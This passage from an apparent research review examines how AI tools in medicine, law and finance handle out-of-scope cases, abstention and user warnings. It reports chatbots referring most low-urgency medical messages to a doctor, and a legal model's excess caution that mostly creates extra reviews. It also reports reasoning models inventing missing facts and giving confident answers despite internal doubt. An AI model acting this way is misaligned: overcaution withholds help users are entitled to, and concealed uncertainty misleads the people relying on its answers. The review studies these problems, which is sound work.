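The referrals were not very selective, however. Two raters had judged 77 of the 227 messages low-urgency, meaning that online advice was enough at first. The four models gave 308 answers to these messages, and based on the published counts, at least 177 of them (57%) must have contained an explicit or urgent referral. Only 4 of the models' 160 answers to high-urgency messages lacked such a referral. A chatbot that sends most people to a doctor will rarely miss an emergency, but its referrals tell users less about whether they need a doctor, and some users can't easily see one.

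Reis and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate most of the answers, including its own, and its agreement with human doctors ranged from moderate to substantial. They did not check whether the medical advice was correct. Both studies used models that are now well over a year old, and any update can change how often a model gives disclaimers or referrals, so the percentages are a poor guide to models released in 2026.

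### Why test scores are not enough to define scope

Bean and colleagues found a serious problem with defining a chatbot's scope by accuracy. A developer might prefer this approach, which means testing the chatbot on many subjects and offering it for those where it does well. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them medical scenarios to treat as if they had happened at home. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

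| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | A little under half | About the same as people using the models |

The control group's result for conditions is an estimate based on the published odds, which were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. On this task, people did worse with a model that could solve almost every case than with a search engine.

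The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations. They often missed it because the user had left something out. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that gave only part of the necessary information. Users also failed to pick out the good suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared with about 39% of those users finally listed, which is hardly better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

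A label giving GPT-4o's own score on these scenarios, 94.7% for identifying conditions, would be accurate, but it would lead a worried parent to expect far better help than the participants got. The usual substitutes for testing with people also failed to reveal the problem. The models generally passed a set of medical exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people.

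A useful statement of scope would therefore have to specify the user as well as the subject. Device law already does this, and sometimes requires makers to test a device with its intended users. No such requirement applies to a general chatbot that isn't a device. Limiting the chatbot to doctors might not solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

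The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully. Newer models may also be better at asking questions. But a higher exam score would not show that the gap had closed, so a developer would have to test with people again, and the original study needed 600 responses for each group. Part of the gap may be easier to close, because a chatbot that recognized it lacked information could ask for the missing symptoms before suggesting a diagnosis.

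## Can an AI system tell that an input lies outside its scope?

Utah's prescription pilot, ASIC's filters and a chatbot that asks for missing symptoms all depend on software detecting cases it should not answer. The software can compare recorded facts with a list of limits, measure how much an input differs from the training data, or decline when the model's confidence is low. The first method works very well for the few limits a list can express, but the other two miss many cases.

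### Fixed checks

A fixed check compares a recorded fact with a written limit. One example is the date-of-birth filter that keeps under-18s out of a skin-lesion tool. Similar checks can cover the file type, the scanner model, the state whose law applies or the size of a debt. These checks take little work to build, and anyone can test them, for example by entering one patient aged 17 and another aged 18 into the skin-lesion tool.

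A fixed check fails when the fact it relies on is missing or false, as when an applicant with an expensive card debt enters zero for the amount owed. It also can't use facts that nobody knows yet. An adult with an undiagnosed rare skin disease passes every check on the record, because the tool is supposed to help find that diagnosis.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Without screening, a diagnostic tool may return a result for an image that has nothing to do with its task. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes such results as "spurious probabilities". Statistical detection tries to catch these images by comparing them with the training data. A common version has four steps:

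1. The developer runs the training images through the model and records the numbers that the model computes internally for each one.
2. The developer summarizes where the images of each type lie, for example by their average and spread.
3. For a new image, the software calculates the distance to the nearest group.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the software flags the image.

Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, called FPR95. Lower is better, and a detector that flagged images at random would score 95%. Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so random guessing would score 50%.

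Detectors do well when out-of-scope images look very different from those the system is meant to read. In *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026), a detector separated 50 brain scans from 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical images with 99% accuracy. That is good enough to catch a clinic uploading the wrong file, but it is little evidence that the detector would flag a brain scan from a patient with an unexpected disease.

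Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, tested the harder problem of detecting kinds of image absent from training, using four sets of skin and tissue images. In one, they trained a classifier on 40 skin conditions and then showed it 158 others. The best existing detector failed to flag 76% of the images of new conditions, and 73% on average across the four sets. Their own method has a physician review up to 5% of cases and uses the answers to adjust the scores of similar later cases. This reduced the average to 60%. The share missed fell from 51% to 22% on one set of tissue images, but only from 76% to 74% on the 158 skin conditions. The study used the correct labels in place of physicians' answers, which would sometimes be wrong.

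In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues tested 24 detectors of unfamiliar images on microscope slides, surgical videos and brain scans. When the unfamiliar images were fairly similar to the training data, the best detector missed only 12% of them, and the runner-up missed 49%. But the best detector seems to have relied largely on differences in equipment and preparation. It was almost perfect on slides that showed a different cell type and came from another species, scanner and institution, but did much worse when the cell type was different and the scanner and institution were the same.

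This is nearly the opposite of what a clinic needs. A new camera could trigger flags for patients whom the tool would assess correctly, while a disease missing from the training data could go unflagged because the clinic photographed it with the usual camera. The flags would still have some value, since new equipment can also make a tool less accurate.

### Low confidence and confident errors

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The software can decline to answer whenever the highest percentage is below, say, 80%. This catches ambiguous cases, such as a lesion that looks halfway between two types. It is much worse at catching unfamiliar cases, because the percentages only compare the answers on the list. A classifier that lists seven types of lesion has to divide 100% among them even if the picture shows an eighth.

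Gutbrod and colleagues trained a model to identify instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it answered "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images but 94% on images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs' kidneys, which were not in its training data. A rule that referred answers below 80% confidence to a person would have referred many familiar images and let most of these errors through. Across the three kinds of image, the basic confidence method had an AUROC of 53% and let through 92% of unfamiliar images.

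A method called conformal prediction sets the threshold more carefully. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used it on medical multiple-choice questions. They took questions with known answers and calculated a score for each one:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct answer

They then found the value *q* that 90% of these scores did not exceed. For a new question, the software keeps every answer whose score is at most *q*. The tool can give an answer if only one remains and decline if several do. The correct answer will be among those kept about 90% of the time if the new questions resemble the ones used to set *q*. Out-of-scope questions break this condition, so the guarantee does not cover them.

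Two numbers show what a tool gains and loses by declining:

- coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases
- selective risk = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. Neither number is very informative alone, because a tool can have a very low selective risk by answering only the easiest cases, just as a retinopathy test can raise its sensitivity by rejecting hard photographs.

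### What a good detector achieves

Suppose 500 of 10,000 cases are out of scope. A detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest, and the tool answers only the unflagged cases. The tool would be wrong on 5% of in-scope cases and 40% of out-of-scope cases, and within each group, flagging is unrelated to whether the tool would be wrong.

| | In scope | Out of scope | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
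| Cases | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 475 | 450 | 925 |
| Answered | 9,025 | 50 | 9,075 |
| Wrong answers without the detector | 475 | 200 | 675 |
| Wrong answers with the detector | 451 | 20 | 471 |

The tool answers 90.75% of cases and flags the other 925 as outside its scope. The error rate falls from 6.75% of all cases to about 5.2% of answered cases. Only 450 of the flags (49%) are correct, and the tool still answers 50 out-of-scope cases. It would have answered 721 of the flagged cases correctly, because it is right 60% of the time even outside its scope. People therefore handle 925 extra cases to prevent 204 errors, assuming they make none themselves.

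The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common out-of-scope cases are. If *p* is the share of cases that are out of scope, *d* the share of these that the detector flags, and *f* the share of in-scope cases it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = *pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

With the same detector, this gives:

| Out-of-scope cases per 10,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Error without the detector | Error among answered cases |
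| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 2,200 | 82% | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 925 | 49% | 6.75% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 585 | 15% | 5.35% | 5.04% |
| 10 | About 509 | 2% | 5.04% | 5.00% |

In the last row, about 98% of flags are false alarms and the error rate hardly changes. A clinic that already filters patients well at intake is closer to this row, so it gains less from a detector than a clinic that doesn't filter patients at all.

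A 90% detection rate is also optimistic for hard cases. The best existing detector in the study by Ye and colleagues caught only about 27% of unfamiliar images at the same 5% rate of false flags. It would miss 363 of 500 out-of-scope cases, and the error rate would fall only to about 6.4%. The 50 or 363 missed cases may also be worse than average, since the model may misread images with high confidence when the detector classes them as familiar.

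### Learning to defer

Passing a case to a person helps only if the person is likelier to get it right. In learning to defer, the developer trains a second model, a router, to estimate this for each case. The tool answers if

chance the tool is right ≥ chance the person is right − cost of asking

where the cost covers the person's time and any delay. If the tool has an 80% chance of being right and a clinician has 95%, the router passes the case on unless asking is very expensive. If the tool has 60% and the clinician 55%, the tool keeps the case, although a simple confidence threshold would have sent it to the clinician. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this line of work to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

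To train the router, a developer needs cases with the correct answer, the tool's answer and a person's answer. Such cases are scarce, so researchers have usually simulated the person's answers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that real radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. Its accuracy figures count each possible finding on each X-ray separately.

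| Who decides | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI assistance | 92.3% |
| Router choosing between AI and radiologists | 92.0% |
| Router that can also choose radiologists with AI assistance | 97.5% |

The ordinary router added nothing, while the router with the third option did much better and deferred 38% of cases. However, a version that received only the name of the finding, such as an enlarged heart, also reached 97.5%. This version could not tell one patient's X-ray from another's, so it must have made the same choice on every X-ray for a given finding. The improvement therefore didn't come from recognizing unusual patients, and a hospital that wants something simple could write those choices down as fixed rules.

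The study also combined several radiologists into one average reader. Radiologists in a real hospital have different strengths, and they change jobs. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) notes that its analysis assumes fixed conditions of use, and that changes in the experts' behavior would need a different model. The problem is worse for an out-of-scope case, because the router has no similar cases from which to estimate either chance.

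### When language models decline to answer

In research on language models, "abstention" means declining to give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the user doesn't give the dog's weight. The models often answered anyway, and on one medical dataset, MediQ, they almost never abstained when they should have. Larger models in the same family were hardly better than smaller ones.

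Training models to reason in steps made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt, but their final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to tell the user.

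The reward used in training is a likely reason that models guess instead of declining to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 1% chance of success is better than "I don't know". In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave partial credit for declining. If declining earns 0.8, then in principle a guess is worth making only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. Simply adding this reward to standard training could produce a model that always declined, so they also changed how the training uses the reward.

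On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the ordinary model always answered, it got about 21% of problems right, and the cautious one got about 18% right. The cautious model then answered 27% of problems (its coverage), and about a third of those answers were wrong (its selective risk). This is a large improvement, but users still could not rely on the answers they received. The model was small, and on AbstentionBench the effect varied by dataset. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another remedy in its title, so the damage from reasoning training seems fixable.

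Unanswerable questions are also hard to detect from a language model's confidence. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that confidence in the answer separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in most of five small models. But it barely separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 54–67%, where 50% is chance. A classifier that read the models' internal numbers reached 97–99%, though word choice alone gave 87% on these questions. On real users' questions, some of which rested on a false assumption, the classifier reached only 69–73% and confidence 50–58%. Developers would therefore do better to set separate thresholds for "this answer may be wrong" and "this question may have no answer".

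### Tests on medicine, law and business advice

Machcha and colleagues removed key details from medical exam questions and, separately, added an option to abstain. Adding the option generally made models more uncertain and more likely to abstain, while removing the details had a much smaller effect. The small effect of missing details is worrying because patients rarely give all the relevant facts at once. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 23 models and found that most had trouble both recognizing that the correct answer was missing and using an option to abstain.

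People without a lawyer may also leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study in which language models silently filled in omitted facts and went on to answer 41.1% of the time.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested models from October 2026 on 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to choose what that case decided (its "holding") from a list, or choose "none of these". For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding in the list with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer. Six ordinary language models chose a holding in 38–86% of these passages. Four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30–61%.

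The most cautious model, Jev, chose "none of these" for 26% of the passages that had a correct holding, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jev was also less accurate on those passages. Judging from the published figures, both models gave a wrong holding for about 18% of all passages, so Jev's caution mostly created extra work.

Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a cheap decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. Needless human reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%, or about one extra review for each wrong citation avoided. Most lawyers would accept the extra reviews, since checking a citation takes minutes and a false one can lead to sanctions. The ordinary models were mostly inexpensive ones on low reasoning settings, so stronger models may do better.

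Whether a model discloses a limit can also depend on how the user asks. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models business statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. When the question was academic, the models pointed this out and withheld a causal conclusion in 92–100% of answers. When the user wanted practical advice to act on, they did so in only 7–18%. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships raised the figure to 71–100%, so the models were able to express the caution they had mostly left out.

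### Giving a language model a boundary

A skin-lesion classifier has a fixed list of answers and a known set of training pictures, so a developer can measure how much a new picture differs from those in the set. A general language model accepts any text, and its training data covers nearly every subject. A question about a child's dose or a lease in another state is therefore statistically similar to its training data. A license, a contract or the maker's statement of intended use puts the question out of scope, and the developer has to build that limit separately.

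One way is to restrict retrieval to an approved collection, such as Ohio's landlord and tenant laws. The software searches the collection for each question, and the model may answer only from the passages found. If no passage is similar enough to the question, the software declines to answer. This can fail when a passage looks relevant but isn't, much like the substituted holdings in Demir's test.

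A topic classifier can also sort questions before they reach the main model, passing on those about eviction and rejecting those about divorce. The developer can measure its errors the same way as a detector's. The classifier needs to check every message because a conversation can change subject, as when a simple debt claim becomes a dispute about a flooded kitchen.

The simplest approach is to instruct the model to abstain when it lacks evidence. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), this instruction eliminated made-up answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in a 50-question test, but it also led to refusals of 10% of the answerable questions. In the larger AbstentionBench test, instructions helped but did not solve the problem. Because instructions leave the decision to the model, separate software must still enforce any limit that matters, as with the fixed debt rule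 for a robo-adviser.

### Which legal duties are testable today

A regulator can test whether an AI tool meets a duty if the regulator can prepare cases where the correct way to handle them is already known. Such cases are easy to prepare for some existing duties and impossible to prepare for others.

| Duty or limit | Possible test | Testable today? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat only adults, or renew only the medicines on a list | Submit cases on both sides of the limit | Yes, and any failure is a defect |
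| Never propose case law | Request many drafts and search them for citations | Yes |
| Filter out unsuitable investors | Submit invented applicants | Yes, once the firm defines "unsuitable" |
| Describe situations in which a device may fail | Measure accuracy in each situation the label names | Partly, because the test can't cover situations nobody has named |
| Pass on cases that are "complex" or raise a safety concern | Have several physicians label cases in advance | Only after the regulator sets a threshold |
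| Recognize every case beyond the tool's competence | None, because nobody can list all such cases | No |

For language models, the regulator also has to define what counts as declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it avoids a direct answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or adding caveats. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) counts any response that gives a legal conclusion as an attempt to answer, even with caveats. The stricter definition is better for a duty to defer, because a tenant who reads "I can't be sure, but you don't need to reply to this notice" has still received an answer.

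A duty to decline out-of-scope cases can be tested, but only with enough cases. If a regulator submits 300 out-of-scope cases of one kind and the tool answers none of them, the regulator can be 95% confident that the tool would answer fewer than 1% of such cases. The result applies only to that kind of case and that version of the model. A maker could pass easily by testing a skin-lesion tool on photographs of cars, so the regulator should choose cases just outside the tool's scope, such as skin diseases missing from the training data, photographed with the usual camera.

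## Do general warnings change how far people rely on AI?

AI tools don't detect every case outside their scope, so they will answer some of those cases, and the user then has to notice the mistakes. Many chatbots carry a short general warning to help with this, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Companies like these warnings because they cost almost nothing and don't require the company to know where its tool fails.

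In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings had the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures they looked at. The conclusion is plausible, but only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general warning. All 18 looked at reliance, but only two looked at skepticism and six at verification, so most of them can't show at which step a warning failed.

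### The three experiments

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people online and gave each two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars of beans to count by eye. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was bad. After every piece of advice, one group saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Of two other groups, one saw highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and the other saw an explanation with the final answer left out.

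The table shows rates of over-reliance and under-reliance calculated from the published results for the disclaimer. It covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, the rates depend on how far a person has to move their answer toward the advice to count as following it.

| Task | Over-reliance without the disclaimer | Over-reliance with it | Under-reliance without it | Under-reliance with it |
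| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSAT questions | 56% | 44% | 34% | 29% |
| Jars, any move toward the advice | 85% | 78% | 9% | 9% |
| Jars, more than halfway | 61% | 53% | 20% | 26% |
| Jars, almost all the way | 32% | 21% | 53% | 61% |

The LSAT result is the best evidence in favor of general warnings. Both kinds of error fell, and the disclaimer was the only one of the three measures that significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. People were 1.17 times as likely to follow good advice as bad without the disclaimer, and 1.62 times as likely with it (p = 0.04). But the researchers made 12 comparisons of this kind without correcting for the number. If none of the measures had any effect, 12 independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about 39% of the time. These tests overlap, so the true figure is lower. The disclaimer also made no significant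 difference to how many questions people finally got right, and there was no similar improvement on the jars.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own notice in an experiment with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases, each deliberately ambiguous between two diagnoses. Whichever diagnosis a student chose, "ChatGPT" argued for the other one. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without it.

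Since neither diagnosis was clearly right, this experiment measured how often students took advice, not whether they relied on it too much. Its result is also less conclusive than its title. The confidence interval for how often students took the advice after seeing the warning runs from roughly 8% to 32%. The students also took unusually little advice overall, about half the average in earlier research on advice-taking, so a warning had little room to reduce it. The warning may have made them think harder. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.059).

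In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether a warning protects people from a particular false or one-sided text. In their first experiment, 603 American adults read either an unrelated article or a biased one in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some readers of the biased article then saw ChatGPT's standard notice. Others read a 174-word passage before the article on why AI produces biased and false statements.

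The standard notice had no significant effect on readers' trust in AI or on how much they agreed with the article's claims. For agreement, the data were almost six times more likely if the notice had no effect than if it had one. The longer passage lowered trust in AI in general, but the article influenced readers who saw that passage about as much as it influenced everyone else.

A second experiment, with 620 people, suggests why. This time the article contained invented experts and statistics, and the researchers told some readers afterward that fact-checkers had found its arguments misleading. This correction reduced the article's influence, and adding a longer, general passage on AI's flaws brought readers back to about the level of people who had never seen the article. Spearing and colleagues suspect that readers who got only the general passage didn't know enough economics to find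 the flaws themselves. That explanation is reasonable, but the correction did not work significantly better than the passage when the two were compared directly.

Results from a few other studies are mixed. Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment in which a disclaimer made Democrats doubt a news story that suited their politics but not one that didn't. Republicans showed the opposite pattern.

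### When less over-reliance means worse decisions

Even a warning that clearly reduces over-reliance can do harm. Suppose an AI tool gives advice in 100 cases and is wrong in 20. Assume that a user who rejects the advice always makes a wrong decision if the advice was right, and a right one if it was wrong.

| | Without a warning | With a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 12 | 8 |
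| Right answers rejected, out of 80 | 16 | 28 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 35% |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 64 |

The warning cuts over-reliance by a third and prevents four mistakes, but it causes twelve others, so users get eight more cases wrong overall.

In general, if *e* is the share of the tool's answers that are wrong, a warning increases the number of correct decisions only when

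*e* × (fall in over-reliance) > (1 − *e*) × (rise in under-reliance)

In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 0.8 × 15 = 12. The condition is harder to meet when the tool is more accurate. If the tool were wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and users reacted the same way, the warning would prevent one mistake and cause about 14.

The assumption fits a choice between two options, such as whether to refer a patient. With five possible answers, someone who rejects the tool's wrong answer may pick another wrong one, so the warning would do even worse. But a lawyer who distrusts a correct citation and looks it up loses two minutes and still has the right citation. A warning is therefore much better if it leads people to check the tool's answers instead of rejecting them.

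Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equal. By that measure, users in the example should ignore the warning and follow every answer, since they would be right 80 times. The warning is worth having if following a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A missed melanoma could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary appointment, but the difference in harm between two ways to summarize a lease is probably smaller.

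The share of advice that is wrong also affects how to read the experiments, because researchers often make the AI wrong half the time to get enough errors to study. In the "more than halfway" row for Bo's jars, over-reliance fell by 8 points and under-reliance rose by 6. With half the advice bad, that means 4 fewer mistakes from over-reliance per 100 cases and 3 more from under-reliance, a small gain. If only a fifth of the advice were bad, there would be 1.6 fewer and 4.8 more, a net loss. A warning can therefore look useful in the laboratory and be harmful on a product that is usually right. These figures are only an illustration, since neither change was statistically significant. The LSAT result doesn't have this problem because both rates fell.

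### Why the effects are weak

One simple explanation is that the notice repeats what people already know. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked reminders that AI can be wrong and preferred prompts to check the results. Some also wanted to know how to check, how often the AI was wrong, and on which subjects.

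Kelley and colleagues advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings. This is probably good advice, but the survey measured which sentences people liked, and a sentence can be unpopular and still work. Respondents also liked hearing that AI is "constantly improving", which is closer to advertising than to a warning. (Several of the researchers work for Google.)

About 75% of people who answered a question on checking said they checked AI output at least sometimes. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people actually did. They gave 199 participants six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and used a browser extension to log the websites participants visited. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. This depended mostly on prior attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and little on the answer itself.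 If that is typical, the people who heed a general warning are mostly those who would have checked anyway. Checking did not guarantee a correct answer either, since participants who used ordinary web search were no more accurate.

Habituation, where people stop responding to a warning after seeing it many times, is probably the most popular explanation. Bo and colleagues suggest that it might stop their own disclaimer from working in long-term use, and that disclaimers may suit new or occasional users best. They didn't test this, and could hardly have done so with four questions and a median session of under ten minutes. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites work in which experienced AI users were often unmoved by disclaimers. Habituation would explain that, but so would experienced users having a better idea of when the AI is right.

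Inattention is a different problem, because a person can overlook a warning the first time. It can't fully explain why warnings have little effect, since Kıyak's students saw a prominent notice and their decisions hardly changed. Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026) compared disclaimers in small type, in bold and in a banner at the top of short advisory texts. The 52 participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the three formats. They also gave an average rating of 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings are poor evidence of the disclaimers' effect.

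People may also read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the tool more. One participant in Todkar's study said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. That remark is a good reason to run an experiment, but it doesn't show that the effect is common. Spearing and colleagues measured trust with and without ChatGPT's notice and found no significant difference, which counts somewhat against a large effect in either direction.

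Marketing may also weaken the warning. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organization that posts the disclaimer usually also promotes the tool as reliable. A patient who opens a chatbot under a hospital's logo may reasonably think the hospital has already checked it. Researchers have barely studied how such marketing affects warnings.

The best-supported explanation is that a general warning gives people no way to tell which answers are wrong. Spearing's readers seem to have had this problem, and experience may not solve it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had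 always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they did not learn the answers, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time.

The experiments involved no warnings, but they suggest that a warning might begin to influence people once they have seen the tool make mistakes. A programmer finds out within minutes that the AI's code doesn't run. A dermatologist who discharges a patient on a tool's advice may not learn of a missed melanoma for a year, if at all, and a tenant who relies on AI advice may never learn that there was a good defense to the eviction.

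### Warnings that did change behavior

Warnings in other fields have sometimes had large effects. In October 2004 the FDA ordered makers of antidepressants to add its most prominent kind of warning, about suicidal thoughts in children and adolescents, and later extended it to young adults. Christine Lu and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2014) found that antidepressant use after the warnings was about 31% below the earlier trend among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults.

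It was also about 15% lower among older adults, whom the warnings did not cover. As in the 100-case example, some of these people may have rejected a treatment that was right for them. Lu and colleagues also found a rise in drug poisonings among adolescents, which they used as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Other researchers dispute that measure, so although the warnings plainly changed what doctors and patients did, it is unclear whether they did more harm than good.

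Unlike "ChatGPT can make mistakes", the antidepressant warning named a harm and the patients at risk, reached doctors who were about to make a decision, and received months of coverage in newspapers and on television. It is therefore weak evidence of how general warnings affect people, and better evidence that a frightening warning can affect people it was not aimed at.

Disclosing a financial conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they didn't. The guessers discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough, so their guesses were less accurate than without one.

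This disclosure concerned motives rather than an AI tool's limits, but the experiment shows that a disclosure can change the behavior of whoever makes it. A company might put less effort into fixing errors once it has a warning to point to. None of the experiments on AI warnings could detect that, because the researchers set the AI's answers in advance.

Disclosures that help people compare products have worked better. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) summarize some of this research in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. Posting hygiene grades in restaurants improved kitchen hygiene and drew customers to the cleaner restaurants. Published ratings of health plans changed which plans people joined. Report cards on health care providers also affected patients' choices, but gave providers a reason to avoid patients who would lower their scores. In each case, readers learned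 that one option was better than another and could choose it.

### Disclosure and the choice of tool

Erlei and colleagues tested whether the same thing works for AI. Participants made 30 decisions about skin photographs, loan applications and hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide alone or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy rating. The ratings were imperfect because a third of the bad systems had high ones.

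Suppose six of the ten systems are bad. A system picked at random is right 45% of the time (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15%), which is worse than the 55% that the researchers expected from people working alone. Six systems have a high rating, and four of those are good, so a system picked from these six is right 65% of the time. Even with an imperfect rating, then, people would do better by delegating to a highly rated system than by working alone.

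Participants used the ratings to avoid bad systems and earned more, unless nearly all the systems were bad. The ratings changed which system they chose, but they delegated about as often overall. This is close to what a regulator would want from a disclosure. A general warning can't have this effect because it applies equally to every product.

One group had full information and could identify the good systems with certainty, but still delegated only about 58% of decisions to them and earned around 20% less than they could have. Nine of the ten systems in this group's market were bad, which may have put people off AI altogether. Still, the result suggests that under-reliance can persist even when people know exactly how good the tool is.

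### Professionals and long-term use

The people in these experiments were mostly online volunteers and students. The closest evidence on practicing doctors comes from a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. In it, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, a far more thorough general warning than a line of text. Physicians who got suggestions with serious errors planted by the researchers showed significantly worse diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free suggestions. Because all the physicians had been trained, the trial doesn't show whether the training helped, only that it didn't fully protect them from the errors.

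Medical students can also be much more suggestible than those in Kıyak's experiment. In a trial with 111 novice students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. The AI in Kıyak's study always contradicted a diagnosis the student had already made, which may be why so few changed their answer. A warning might do more for students who see the AI's answer before forming their own view, but neither study tested this.

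None of these experiments tested a warning on practicing lawyers or financial advisers, whose reactions could be quite different. A lawyer who could be fined for a false citation has a stronger reason to heed a warning than a volunteer who could earn a 26-cent bonus, but has less time to act on it when there are 40 documents to file.

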